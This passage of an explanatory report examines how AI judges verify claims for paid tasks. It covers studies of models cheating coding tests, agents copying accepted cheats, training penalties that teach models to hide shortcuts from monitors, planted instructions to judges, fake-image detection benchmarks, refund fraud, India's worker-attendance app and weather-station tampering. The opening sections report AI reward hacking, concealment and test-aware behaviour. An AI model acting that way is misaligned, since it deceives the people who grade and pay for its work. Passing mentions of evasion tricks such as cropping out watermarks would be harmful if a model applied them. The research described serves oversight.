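| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any invented documents. So the main effect was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is reassuring only if the buyer's judge detects dishonesty.

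Training a model to cheat also made it adapt more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often a model used a style of code when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the opposite. The difference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

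The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one older model, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no effect in another model wouldn't prove that model safe. Still, a buyer has reason to ask what kind of judge an agent's developer used in training. If it resembled the buyer's own judge, the agent may have had thousands of chances to learn what such a judge accepts.

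### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Agents can also adapt while they work, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that fooled the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

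Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that shared a file of everyone's code from the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the shared file was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which defined accepted code as code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. The agents who received it knew the rule for acceptance, as claimants do in strategic classification when the Jury tells them its rule.

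Rejecting cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, also cheated. Noting in the file that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Cheating could also carry over to new work. When agents started a second problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

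Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Fourteen of the experiments, including the one that produced the 94% figure, used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid's setting probably encouraged cheating more than most paid work would, because the honest code could never pass, whereas an honest worker in Times Square can usually get paid. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would appear and spread in a real system. Except in the reviewer experiment, a simple test determined what was accepted. An AI judge might be harder to fool, or cheats that exploit its mistakes might be harder for other agents to copy.

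### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Penalising an agent for visible cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but solution features that tend to go with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

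If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only words related to cheating would still have reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. This supports the idea that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning cheating, though it's weaker evidence about why cheating increased. The same thing could happen if a developer trained an agent on the verdicts of a judge that reads the agent's reasoning and lowers its score for admitting a shortcut. The agent might then produce more of the persuasive accounts that misled judges of web tasks.

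A claimant can also plant instructions to the judge inside a submitted document or image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that some models follow such instructions most of the time, while others almost never do.

### Testing the judge again

A judge's error rates should come with the date they were measured. At curl, the share of reports that were genuine fell from about 15% in 2024 to 5% in early 2025, and was back to 15% or 16% by April 2026. The false reports also changed as the tools for writing them improved. A judge's results on 2025 reports would therefore have been a poor guide to its performance on 2026 reports.

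The false claims in a new test should therefore be recent and include some that the judge accepted. To find these, the platform needs to check a random sample of all claims independently. Its own rejections are already labelled, but a test made only of those would show a false acceptance rate near zero, because it would leave out every false claim the judge had accepted.

A sample of 50 false claims is enough to detect a large rise in the share the judge accepts. Suppose the judge originally accepted 5% of false claims, and the platform investigates whenever the judge accepts six or more of the 50. If the rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate has risen to 20%, the platform has about a 95% chance of noticing. Finding 50 false claims takes about 500 checks when 10% of claims are false, so a small platform may need months.

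Waiting for the next scheduled test could be too slow. In some of Vaid's experiments, 256 agents could each see the code of six neighbours, one planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked any submission as accepted. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When a platform confirms a false acceptance, it should immediately look for similar claims among those it has already paid. It also makes sense to retest when a widely used agent gets a new version, or when the platform publishes more detail about how it decides.

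Claimants shouldn't be able to tell when they are being tested. The late version of o3 was far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that changed their answer because they suspected a test. An agent that behaves this way could pass a special evaluation and still send false claims on paid jobs. The platform should therefore check a sample of ordinary paid jobs, chosen only after the claims have arrived.

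## Can an AI judge recognise fabricated photos and documents?

A worker asked to hold a sign in Times Square could skip the job and still send a photo that seems to show them doing it. They could generate the whole scene with an image generator, add the sign to a real picture of themselves in the square, or send a real picture from a job they did last month.

Software that looks for traces of generation or editing may catch the generated scene and the added sign. It cannot catch last month's picture, because the camera recorded every pixel and only the claim about the date is false. To discover that, a judge needs outside information, such as an earlier copy of the picture. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded genuine photos with false captions from its fakes for this reason.

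### Fakes collected from the internet

Yu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, built a test set using fakes that had circulated online. Many earlier sets took their images straight from image generators or from accounts that openly post AI images. They used AI models to search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for candidates. People then checked the proof that each image was fake, such as the creator's admission or the original photo. The set has 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects.

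Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on these images. Ten were visual detectors, which are trained to score how likely an image is to be fake. Six were language models specially trained to spot fakes, and eight were general-purpose models of the kind a platform would probably use as an AI judge. The general-purpose models received only the image and a request to say whether it was real or fake and briefly explain why.

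The general-purpose models averaged 73% balanced accuracy, compared with 60% for the specially trained models and 58% for the visual detectors. Guessing would score 50%. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and flagged 1.57% of the real photos.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 photos and 2% of them are fake. Gemini 3.8 Flash would catch 120 of the 200 fakes. It would also flag about 154 of the 9,800 genuine photos, so fewer than half of its roughly 274 flags would be correct.

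| System | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Fakes caught, of 200 | Honest claimants flagged, of 9,800 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 120 | 154 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 (general-purpose) | 57.3% | 3.1% | 115 | 307 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general-purpose) | 40.5% | 1.7% | 81 | 169 | 32% |
| B-Free (visual detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 73 | 307 | 19% |
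| FakeVLM (specially trained) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 133 | 4,854 | 3% |

The 2% share of fake photos is an assumption. If more than about 2.5% of the photos were fake, most of Gemini's flags would be correct. FakeVLM detected the largest share of fakes of any system, but it would wrongly flag nearly half of the honest claimants.

The figure of 154 is also uncertain. Gemini flagged only 10 of the 638 real photos, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.9% and 2.9%, or roughly 80 to 280 honest claimants. Also, 72% of the real photos came from three broadcasters' websites, and the rate for workers' hurried phone pictures may be higher or lower than for press photos.

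### Why earlier tests looked better

All ten visual detectors did worse on this set than on earlier ones. Two detectors that Yu and colleagues had trained themselves dropped the most. One, PE-518, averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier test sets but 61% on the new one. The specially trained language models scored 10 to 23 percentage points lower on the new set. The researchers didn't run the general-purpose models on the earlier sets.

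PE-518 caught 93% of fakes on the earlier sets but only 23% on the new one, while flagging slightly fewer real photos than before. Setting it to flag photos more readily would help very little, because its AUROC, which measures how well it separates fakes from real photos across all thresholds, fell from 0.99 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic fakes, small edits, and the compression and cropping that happen when people share images. Their test doesn't separate these causes. How they found the images may also matter, because fact-checkers have less reason to write about fakes that convince nobody. Payment claims probably have a similar bias towards good fakes, since a claimant can make several and send the most convincing one.

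The general-purpose models could also use public facts to judge some of the images. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires. Most payment claims can't be checked this way, because they depend on private details such as what a customer's kitchen looked like yesterday.

Text around an image also helped the models catch fakes. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping reduced the share that Gemini caught from 78% to 60%, and the share that general-purpose models caught fell by 13 points on average. The drop was 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the claim. There was no drop on posts where cropping removed neither. A claimant can therefore make a fake harder to catch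 by cropping out a generator's watermark.

Yu and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or kept it low, so the models might do better with more reasoning. The test included no Claude or GPT-6 models.

Using several systems helps somewhat, but they tend to miss the same fakes. At least three quarters of the 24 systems accepted each of 222 fakes, or 37% of the total. For 96 of these fakes, at least three quarters of the systems of each of the three types accepted the fake.

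Still, B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini missed. If a platform flagged an image whenever either system classified it as fake, it would catch 73% of the fakes and flag at most 4.7% of the real photos. In the example of 10,000 photos, it would catch 26 more fakes than with Gemini alone and flag up to 307 more honest people. Fewer than half of all pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model had a higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

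### When only one detail is false

Someone submitted one edited photo in the set as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard, according to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, which Yu and colleagues cite. The original shows two vehicles parked in front of a building. The edited version removes the vehicles and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

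An AI judge checking whether the vehicles had gone would correctly find none in this photo and approve the claim. Comparing it with an older picture of the site wouldn't expose the fake, because the photo shows the right building. The only false detail is the absence of vehicles, which the payment depends on.

Yu and colleagues tested AI systems on 20 pairs of images, each made up of an original and an edited version. On 17 of the pairs, most systems accepted both versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged both versions correctly on eight pairs, Kimi K3 on seven and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the models, but even the best result, eight out of 20, is poor.

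*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) suggests why detectors struggle with such images. It argues that they judge a local edit mainly by traces that editing leaves across the whole image, not by the new content. Its test set has 30,000 real photos, each with two altered versions, and half of the edits cover less than 5% of the picture. If this is right, a claimant could remove much of what these detectors look for by pasting only the changed patch back into the original photo.

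A fake photo can also show a hazard that doesn't exist. In September 2025, four fire trucks went to a reported truck fire in Manila, according to the Daily Tribune's *Firefighters 'duped' by AI-generated truck blaze* (2025). The firefighters found the truck undamaged and realised that the photo of the fire was AI-generated. Anyone visiting the Chinese site would have seen the parked vehicles just as easily.

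### People and models on photos of damaged goods

Most of the images in WildAIGC-Bench show news events, politics and other public subjects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used pictures closer to those submitted with payment claims. They collected 200 real photos of things such as dented cars, spoiled food, delivered parcels and receipts. GPT-4o described each photo, and six image generators each made one fake per description, for 1,200 fakes in total. Four general-purpose models judged all the images, and 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten fake ones, knowing that some were AI-generated.

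The people caught 65% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 36% of the real photos. If they did the same with the 10,000 submissions, they would catch about 131 fakes and accuse about 3,500 honest claimants. Ordinary reviewers would probably accuse fewer people and miss more fakes, because they don't expect half of the photos to be fake. The slowest answers were less accurate than the fastest, probably because people spent more time on the hard images.

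The models made the opposite error, by accepting fakes as real. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, caught only 58% of the fakes, and GPT-5.1 caught 32%. None of the four called any of the 200 real photos fake, although with a sample of that size the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.5%.

These averages combine very different detection rates for different generators. On average, the models caught 98% of the images from Qwen Image Plus but only 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. People caught 48.5% of the latter, no better than chance. A claimant can choose which generator to use. If all 200 fakes in the example came from Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3 Flash would catch about 28 of them.

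The models did poorly partly because they were cautious about calling images fake. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the stated confidence to score how fake each image looked. Gemini 3 Flash scored a fake above a real photo 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. It apparently detected more fakery than its verdicts showed, but it called an image fake only when the evidence was very strong.

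A platform that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person would miss many fakes, because GPT-5.1 accepted many of them with complete confidence. It was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. The mix of images exaggerates this gap, because the model was usually sure that an image was real and six out of seven were fake.

People sometimes noticed things that the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models accepted it and cited features such as natural lighting and texture.

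All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. The errors of people and models overlapped less, but most people and most models were still wrong on the same 15% of the images. Three dedicated detectors, all older designs, did far worse, catching 0% to 9% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues recommend combining human review and AI screening with provenance records, which are signed data about where a file came from.

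AI models do better on some easier tasks, such as picking out the fake from a pair of images. In *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026), GPT-5.2 was shown a real portrait beside a generated one and identified the fake 82.5% of the time. But a company reviewing a damage claim has no genuine photo of the same damage for comparison.

### Receipts, invoices and bank statements

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that employers reimburse expenses from pictures of receipts and banks accept photographed cheques. Image generators used to garble text, which made fake documents easy to spot, but newer ones can produce a page without garbled text.

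For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false documents and screenshots in Chinese and English. A hundred of them were "credential records", such as receipts, invoices, order pages and certificates. The rest included official notices, chat windows, charts and exam papers. They also gathered 450 real images of the same kinds to measure false alarms.

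The 15 general-purpose models caught 31% of the fakes on average and flagged 17% of the real images. Yang and colleagues also report that the models caught an average of only 10.5% of fakes when allowed to flag at most 5% of real images. This figure is so low partly because many models couldn't be adjusted to flag slightly fewer images. Gemini 3.1 Flash, for example, caught 46.5% with its ordinary verdicts but only 1.5% within the 5% limit, because its confidence scores hardly separated fakes from real images.

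| System | All fakes caught | Credential records caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75% | 78% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 90% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 89% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Average of 15 general-purpose models | 31% | 50% | 17.1% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. A company that checked receipts with Claude Opus 4.6 might catch nine in ten fakes, while one that used Gemini 3.1 Pro would miss about nine in ten. Yang and colleagues don't give a separate figure for receipts, though, and all the fakes came from one generator, GPT Image 2. A detector that recognises that generator's style could do much worse on images from another. Hive AI's result is more credible than a vendor's own estimate because outside researchers measured it, but it has the same limitation.

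The models also caught fewer fakes when the images were made to look like photos of a screen (18%) than when they were clean digital images (34%). Blur, glare and a crooked angle are normal in photos of screens, so they offer an innocent explanation for a fake's defects. Forgery is therefore harder to detect on a platform that accepts a photo of an invoice on a monitor than on one that requires the original file.

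The models' explanations for accepting fakes mentioned an orderly layout or template 66% of the time. These may not be the real reasons for the verdicts, but an orderly layout is a bad reason to accept something as real, since a generator can copy a layout as easily as anything else.

Twenty university students judged a sample of 100 fakes and 100 real images. Individually, they caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 36% of the real images, almost the same rates as the people in Tan and colleagues' test of photos. With a majority vote of five students, the rates were 63% and 27%.

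A forger can also alter a genuine file instead of making a new one. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit 47 real bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. The agents replaced each owner's name, address and account details with those of three invented loan applicants but kept the fonts, layout and amounts, which gave 134 forged PDFs. Three people with experience of loan review each checked one applicant's documents without knowing they were forged.

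Only 14 (11%) of the reviewers' 132 judgments mentioned real evidence of forgery. In all 14, the evidence was a mismatched identifier, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of the 23 files that contained conflicting identifiers, and in 5 of the 78 files whose identifiers conflicted only with those in another file. They also complained about odd backgrounds and cropped transactions, but the genuine statements had the same features.

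Three reviewers are too few to show how loan officers perform in general, and the study included no genuine documents with which to measure false alarms. The researchers are also linked to Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection. But software can easily compare account numbers across 45 files, which is tedious for a person, so a judge that did only this might find forgeries that look perfect. If the forger had changed every number consistently, the judge would find nothing, and the lender would have to ask the bank.

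### What insurers and shops have seen

Laboratory tests don't show how often claimants send fabricated images. The insurer Aviva (2026) says it identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its brands in 2025. These figures cover every kind of claims fraud, including exaggerated injuries and inflated repair bills, and leave out any fraud that Aviva didn't detect. Aviva says a growing number of claims come with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but it doesn't say how many.

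Aviva's figures suggest that small edits may matter more than invented scenes. Fraud in its home insurance business rose by 15% and often involved customers exaggerating the damage in an otherwise genuine claim. Aviva doesn't say how many of them altered a photo, but making a real water stain look larger takes only a local edit, the kind of fake that detectors handle worst.

About 9% of the goods that Americans returned in 2025, by value, involved some kind of fraud, according to retail industry figures in Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*. The article's writer had seen no credible data on how much of this fraud involved AI. Published warnings about invoice fraud also don't link documented cases to any particular image generator, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

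Individual cases of buyers faking evidence to get refunds are well documented. Many come from China, where some platforms refund buyers without requiring them to return the goods. China Daily (2025), citing a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a seller named Gao who sent a customer eight live crabs in November 2025. The customer reported that six were dead and sent photos and videos as proof. Gao paid 195 yuan (about $28) in compensation, then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs didn't match between the photos and the videos. Gao shared these doubts online, and the police investigated and found that the buyer had faked the video with AI. They recovered the money and detained the buyer for eight days.

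Gao caught the fake by knowing something about the order, not by finding a flaw in the image. But this happened after the payment, and confirming it took a police investigation, which most sellers wouldn't get. A fruit seller in the same China Daily report had filmed every package before sending it, but still lost the complaint for lack of evidence. The platform's service centre said it couldn't tell whether the buyers' photos were AI-generated, and the orders came to less than the 1,000 yuan needed to open a fraud case.

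Some buyers alter a genuine photo. Lu reported in the South China Morning Post that people had photographed fruit they received and asked an AI tool to make it look mouldy. Such a photo shows the fruit and box the seller sent, so a seller who compares it with a packing video may find no difference except the mould, which could have grown in transit.

For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues interviewed 29 merchants and platform staff who had dealt with such fraud. One platform worker said the platform basically approves refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan (about $3) and treats them as a cost of business. Another described a chatbot that mistook AI-generated images for evidence of real quality problems. An automated system made the decision in these cases, but interviews can't show how often it was wrong.

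The merchants themselves look for damage that makes no physical sense, such as a plastic phone case snapped neatly down the middle, and examine the data that a camera writes into the file. They also ask for more angles or a video, since it is hard to generate images of an object that are consistent from every side. But customers often refuse to send a video, and the crab case shows that they can fake one. For cheap goods, proving the fraud can cost more than the refund.

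Merchants also post suspicious pictures in group chats to see whether anyone recognises them. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues about a buyer who used a single altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. Each shop would have seen only an ordinary complaint about one damaged product.

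## How have real photos and sensor readings supported false claims?

A claimant can support a false claim with an unaltered photo or an accurate sensor reading. The photo may show people who are only posing as workers, and the thermometer may be measuring air that somebody has heated. In India, the government found repeated misuse of the photos that rural workers needed to get their wages. At an airport near Paris, suspect temperature readings decided bets worth thousands of dollars.

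The evidence in both cases was misleading, so an AI judge that read every photo and number perfectly would still have approved some of the same claims. Neither case resulted from an AI judge's mistake. The Indian app at first stored photos without judging them, and the betting site took one number from one weather station.

### Two photos a day

A 2005 Indian law guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, on jobs such as digging ponds and building roads. The programme, MGNREGS, had a long-standing problem with fake workers. According to Scroll, an Indian news site, contractors employ fewer people than the attendance sheet lists and keep the extra wages, while officials ignore the fraud or take part.

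In 2021 the government launched a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), to make this harder. The site supervisor records attendance and photographs the workers at the start of the working day, then photographs them again at the end. The app stamps each photo with the time and location. If there is no signal, the supervisor can upload the photos later. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), a written reply to parliament, says that using the app became mandatory on 1 January 2023 for all works except those for individual beneficiaries.

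The stamps show where and when the phone took a picture, but not who is in it or what they did between the two photos. This matters because the programme pays for output. A worker who finishes half of the assigned task earns half of the wage, as Chakradhar Buddha of the advocacy group LibTech India explains in The Wire. Supervisors and engineers measure the work separately, so the photos are evidence only of attendance.

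### What people uploaded

In spring 2023, Scroll's reporters looked at a random sample of uploads from six districts in five states. One photo showed four men digging a pond, seen from behind, while the attendance sheet listed ten workers, including at least two women. Another showed a deserted road where two people were supposed to be working. The photo for a Rajasthan site with ten listed workers was completely black. BOOM reported that researchers in Bihar found pictures of cows and ceilings. Neither report includes a count of bad photos, so it's unclear from them how common such photos were.

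Anyone who opened these pictures would have seen the problem. Reena Devi, a site supervisor in Bihar, told Scroll about a method that is much harder to spot. She said some contractors gather random people at the site, photograph them and upload the picture, and the attendance goes through no matter what the photo shows. The state's commissioner for the programme rejected the claim that nobody checks, and said officials share the attendance sheets in WhatsApp groups covering all 8,067 of Bihar's village councils.

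The ministry acknowledged the misuse in a letter to state governments on 8 July 2025. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists seven kinds of misuse, which are the first seven rows of this table. The other columns give a rough judgement of how someone could detect each one.

| Misuse | Visible in the day's upload and attendance sheet? | Further evidence that would expose it |
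|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photo | Usually | None needed |
| Photo of an older photo | Sometimes | Earlier uploads |
| Number of workers doesn't match the record | Yes, by counting | None needed |
| Men and women don't match the record | Often | Interviews with the people named |
| Same photo on several attendance sheets | No | Photos from the other sheets |
| Morning and afternoon photos don't match | Often | Interviews with the people named |
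| No afternoon photo | Yes | None needed |
| Passers-by pose as the workers | No | Stored pictures of the workers' faces |
| Real workers pose, then leave | No | Measurement of the finished work |

Reena Devi described passers-by posing for photos, while the case of workers who pose and then leave is hypothetical. An AI judge that compared each photo with its attendance sheet could probably have caught many of the seven problems the ministry listed. But it would have had no reason to reject a sharp, recent photo of ten people at the right pond, whoever they were.

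The app refused to record a new day's attendance if the previous afternoon's photo was missing, but many supervisors also got around this rule by uninstalling and reinstalling the app. Presumably the app kept its record of the missing photo on the phone, so reinstalling erased that record.

The app's two group photos, taken hours apart, can't show whether an excavator did the digging in between. Officials in the rural development department nevertheless said in Deccan Herald that the app had solved the problem of contractors sometimes using machines and claiming wages for the work. The app may have made this fraud less convenient, since the contractor now has to bring people to the site.

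### Four levels of checks on the same photo

The ministry's letter ordered people to do the checks that the app had been meant to automate. According to Buddha, village councils had to verify every photo. Officials then had to recheck 20% of the photos at the block level (a block is a group of villages), 10% at the district level and 5% at the state level. They also had to keep verified photos for a year or until a social audit, a public review of the programme's records and works.

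Suppose a village official colludes with a contractor and approves a photo of an empty road. If officials at each higher level pick their share of photos independently and at random, the chance that at least one of them opens this photo is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 32%. If the contractor uploads ten such photos, the chance that a higher official opens at least one is about 98%. The checks could therefore catch contractors who often send crude fakes, if the officials who open the photos look carefully and act on what they see.

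They would help much less against a staged crowd. All four levels look at the same picture, so a fourth opinion adds little if the picture shows no sign of the fraud. A block official would learn more by driving to the pond and asking for the ten workers by name than by looking at the photo.

Checking the photos also takes considerable work. Uttar Pradesh alone had more than 70,000 attendance sheets on 25 March 2023, according to Scroll. With two photos per sheet, state staff would have to check about 7,000 photos a day to cover 5% of them. Assuming 30 seconds per photo, that would take 58 hours, or about seven people working full-time. The ministry told the states to use existing staff.

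### Honest workers who lost pay

The July 2025 letter also tied wages more closely to the photos. A worker with both photos could earn the full wage, a worker with one could earn half, and a worker with none got nothing. Full pay still required finishing the task, so the photos could only reduce an honest worker's wage. In Bihar, where the daily wage was 210 rupees in 2023, a worker who finished the task but had no afternoon photo would have received 105 rupees.

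Reports of lost pay go back to the app's early days. Article 14's *NREGA Workers Are Losing Wages Because Of Mandatory App Attendance* (2022) reported that workers in Rajasthan, mostly women, struggled to register their presence because of poor networks and a lack of smartphones. A supervisor told Deccan Herald that she had lost two days' work in a week and that the workers blamed her. In IndiaSpend's *Flawed MGNREGS Attendance App Impacts Workers' Pay*, workers at a long protest in Delhi and others in Jharkhand said they had trouble getting their wages because the app worked poorly in areas without a phone network.

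The Ministry of Rural Development gave a very different account in its reply to parliament on 29 July 2025, saying that no loss of work or wages because of the app had come to its notice. It pointed to the offline mode and to local officials' power to grant exemptions when an upload fails. Supervisors had recorded 95.59% of that financial year's attendance through the app, and the national complaints portal had received 95 complaints about it, of which 57 had been closed. In a second reply in August, *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), the ministry added that officials could now draw up wage lists on the day of the work, which had taken longer with paper attendance.

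Faster wage lists are a benefit if they lead to faster payment. But the other figures don't show that workers were paid what they had earned. The 95.59% appears to be a share of recorded attendance, which would leave out anyone whose day of work was never recorded. The 95 complaints are a poor measure of lost wages, because many affected workers have little access to smartphones or the internet. Buddha notes that most of them can't easily check whether their attendance went through, although the photos stay online for 15 days.

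In the same reply, the ministry said that nobody had reported discrepancies between the app's data and the physical attendance sheets. Three weeks earlier, it had complained in a letter of mismatched head counts. Both statements could be literally true, because the ministry compared the app's records with the app's photos in the letter and with paper sheets in the reply. The records and the sheets could match if the same contractor had inflated both.

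The evidence that some honest workers lost pay is fairly strong, because similar accounts come from several states over several years and the half-pay rule allows it. The number of honest workers who lost pay is unknown. Most accounts come from journalists, protesters and advocates, who are more likely to hear from people with a problem, and nobody seems to have measured the app's false rejection rate. Buddha asked the government for the records of its pilot and was told "No information available", though the ministry later told others that it had run one in Rajasthan.

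### Faces instead of group photos

Later versions of the app added head counts and then facial authentication, which compares a worker's face with a stored image. This guards against passers-by posing as workers. In April 2026, Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Buddha reported LibTech India's findings from three southern states in The Wire. At one site in Karnataka, about 30 workers waited five hours for the app to record their attendance, and it recognised one of them in nearly 45 minutes of attempts. A man who had been in the programme for over a decade lost three days of work because the app couldn't match his face. After repeated failures, another worker put talcum powder on his face and the app then accepted him, though this may have been a coincidence.

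Field accounts from Andhra Pradesh suggested that 30% to 40% of workers couldn't get their attendance properly recorded. This is a rough estimate from places with known problems, not a national error rate. Unlike the earlier false claims, these failures involved mistakes by an automated check, which mostly harmed honest workers. Kuruva and Buddha also report that the app could be fooled by a video of a worker's face when the worker was somewhere else.

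A system that wrongly rejects people can create a new opportunity for corruption. In one village, about 150 workers lost their attendance records because the app failed. Kuruva and Buddha report that when the workers asked local officials to correct the records, the officials demanded a lump sum. Honest workers have to make such a payment out of wages they have already earned, whereas a contractor who hires ghost workers can treat it as a business expense.

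The app compares faces against a reference photo from an identity check called e-KYC. Kuruva and Buddha write that only 147 million of the 273 million registered workers (54%) had completed the check. The government's figure is 95%, according to SuperKalam's *All workers shifted to VB-G RAM G; e-KYC not mandatory*, but it covers only the 108 million workers classed as active. By that count, about 5.7 million of them hadn't completed the check. The ministry says these workers can get work without it.

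India replaced the programme on 1 July 2026 with VB-G RAM G, which guarantees 125 days of work a year and still uses the app. On 23 October the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched an upgraded version of the app developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026), a Hindi report from the PTI news agency, lists AI-based face verification, checks for tampering with the phone or app, and liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is pointed at a living person rather than a picture or video. Chouhan said complaints about fake attendance and about wages claimed in other people's names had made stronger checks necessary.

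A separate AI system now compares photos and flags suspicious or reused ones. The government withholds wage lists and payment orders until the entries pass verification. Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reports that wages also depend on a check of an electronic measurement book, which records the work done, and that there is an alternative procedure for elderly and disabled workers. How much AI decides isn't entirely clear. In July, Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that AI would flag irregularities in the programme and leave the final decision to people.

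If these features work, liveness detection should stop the video trick, face verification should keep passers-by from being counted as present, and the photo comparison should catch pictures that appear on several attendance sheets. Jagran and Nai Dunia give no error rates for any of them. A stricter face check could turn away more honest workers, particularly if the stored image is poor.

The measurement book is the most useful second source, because it covers the work that the wages pay for. Ten names on the attendance sheet should correspond to roughly ten people's digging, and an inspector can measure a pond weeks after the workers have gone home. But Nikhil Dey, a campaigner for workers' rights, told Scroll that engineers entered false measurements for work that nobody had done. An electronic measurement book can contain the same false entries as a paper one. Exposing them would take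 someone from outside the local administration, for example through a social audit. The 2005 law provided for such audits, but the government didn't fund them properly, according to Rajendran Narayanan of LibTech India in The Federal.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Sensors avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on a supervisor to take a picture. But people have tried to cheat at weather betting for about a century. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a weather instrument instead of bribing an official.

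Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, including the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. In early April, it settled those bets with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. On 6 April the temperature was around 18°C all afternoon. At about 7 p.m. the reading rose to 22°C, then fell back. Euronews (2026) reports that the rise took twelve minutes.

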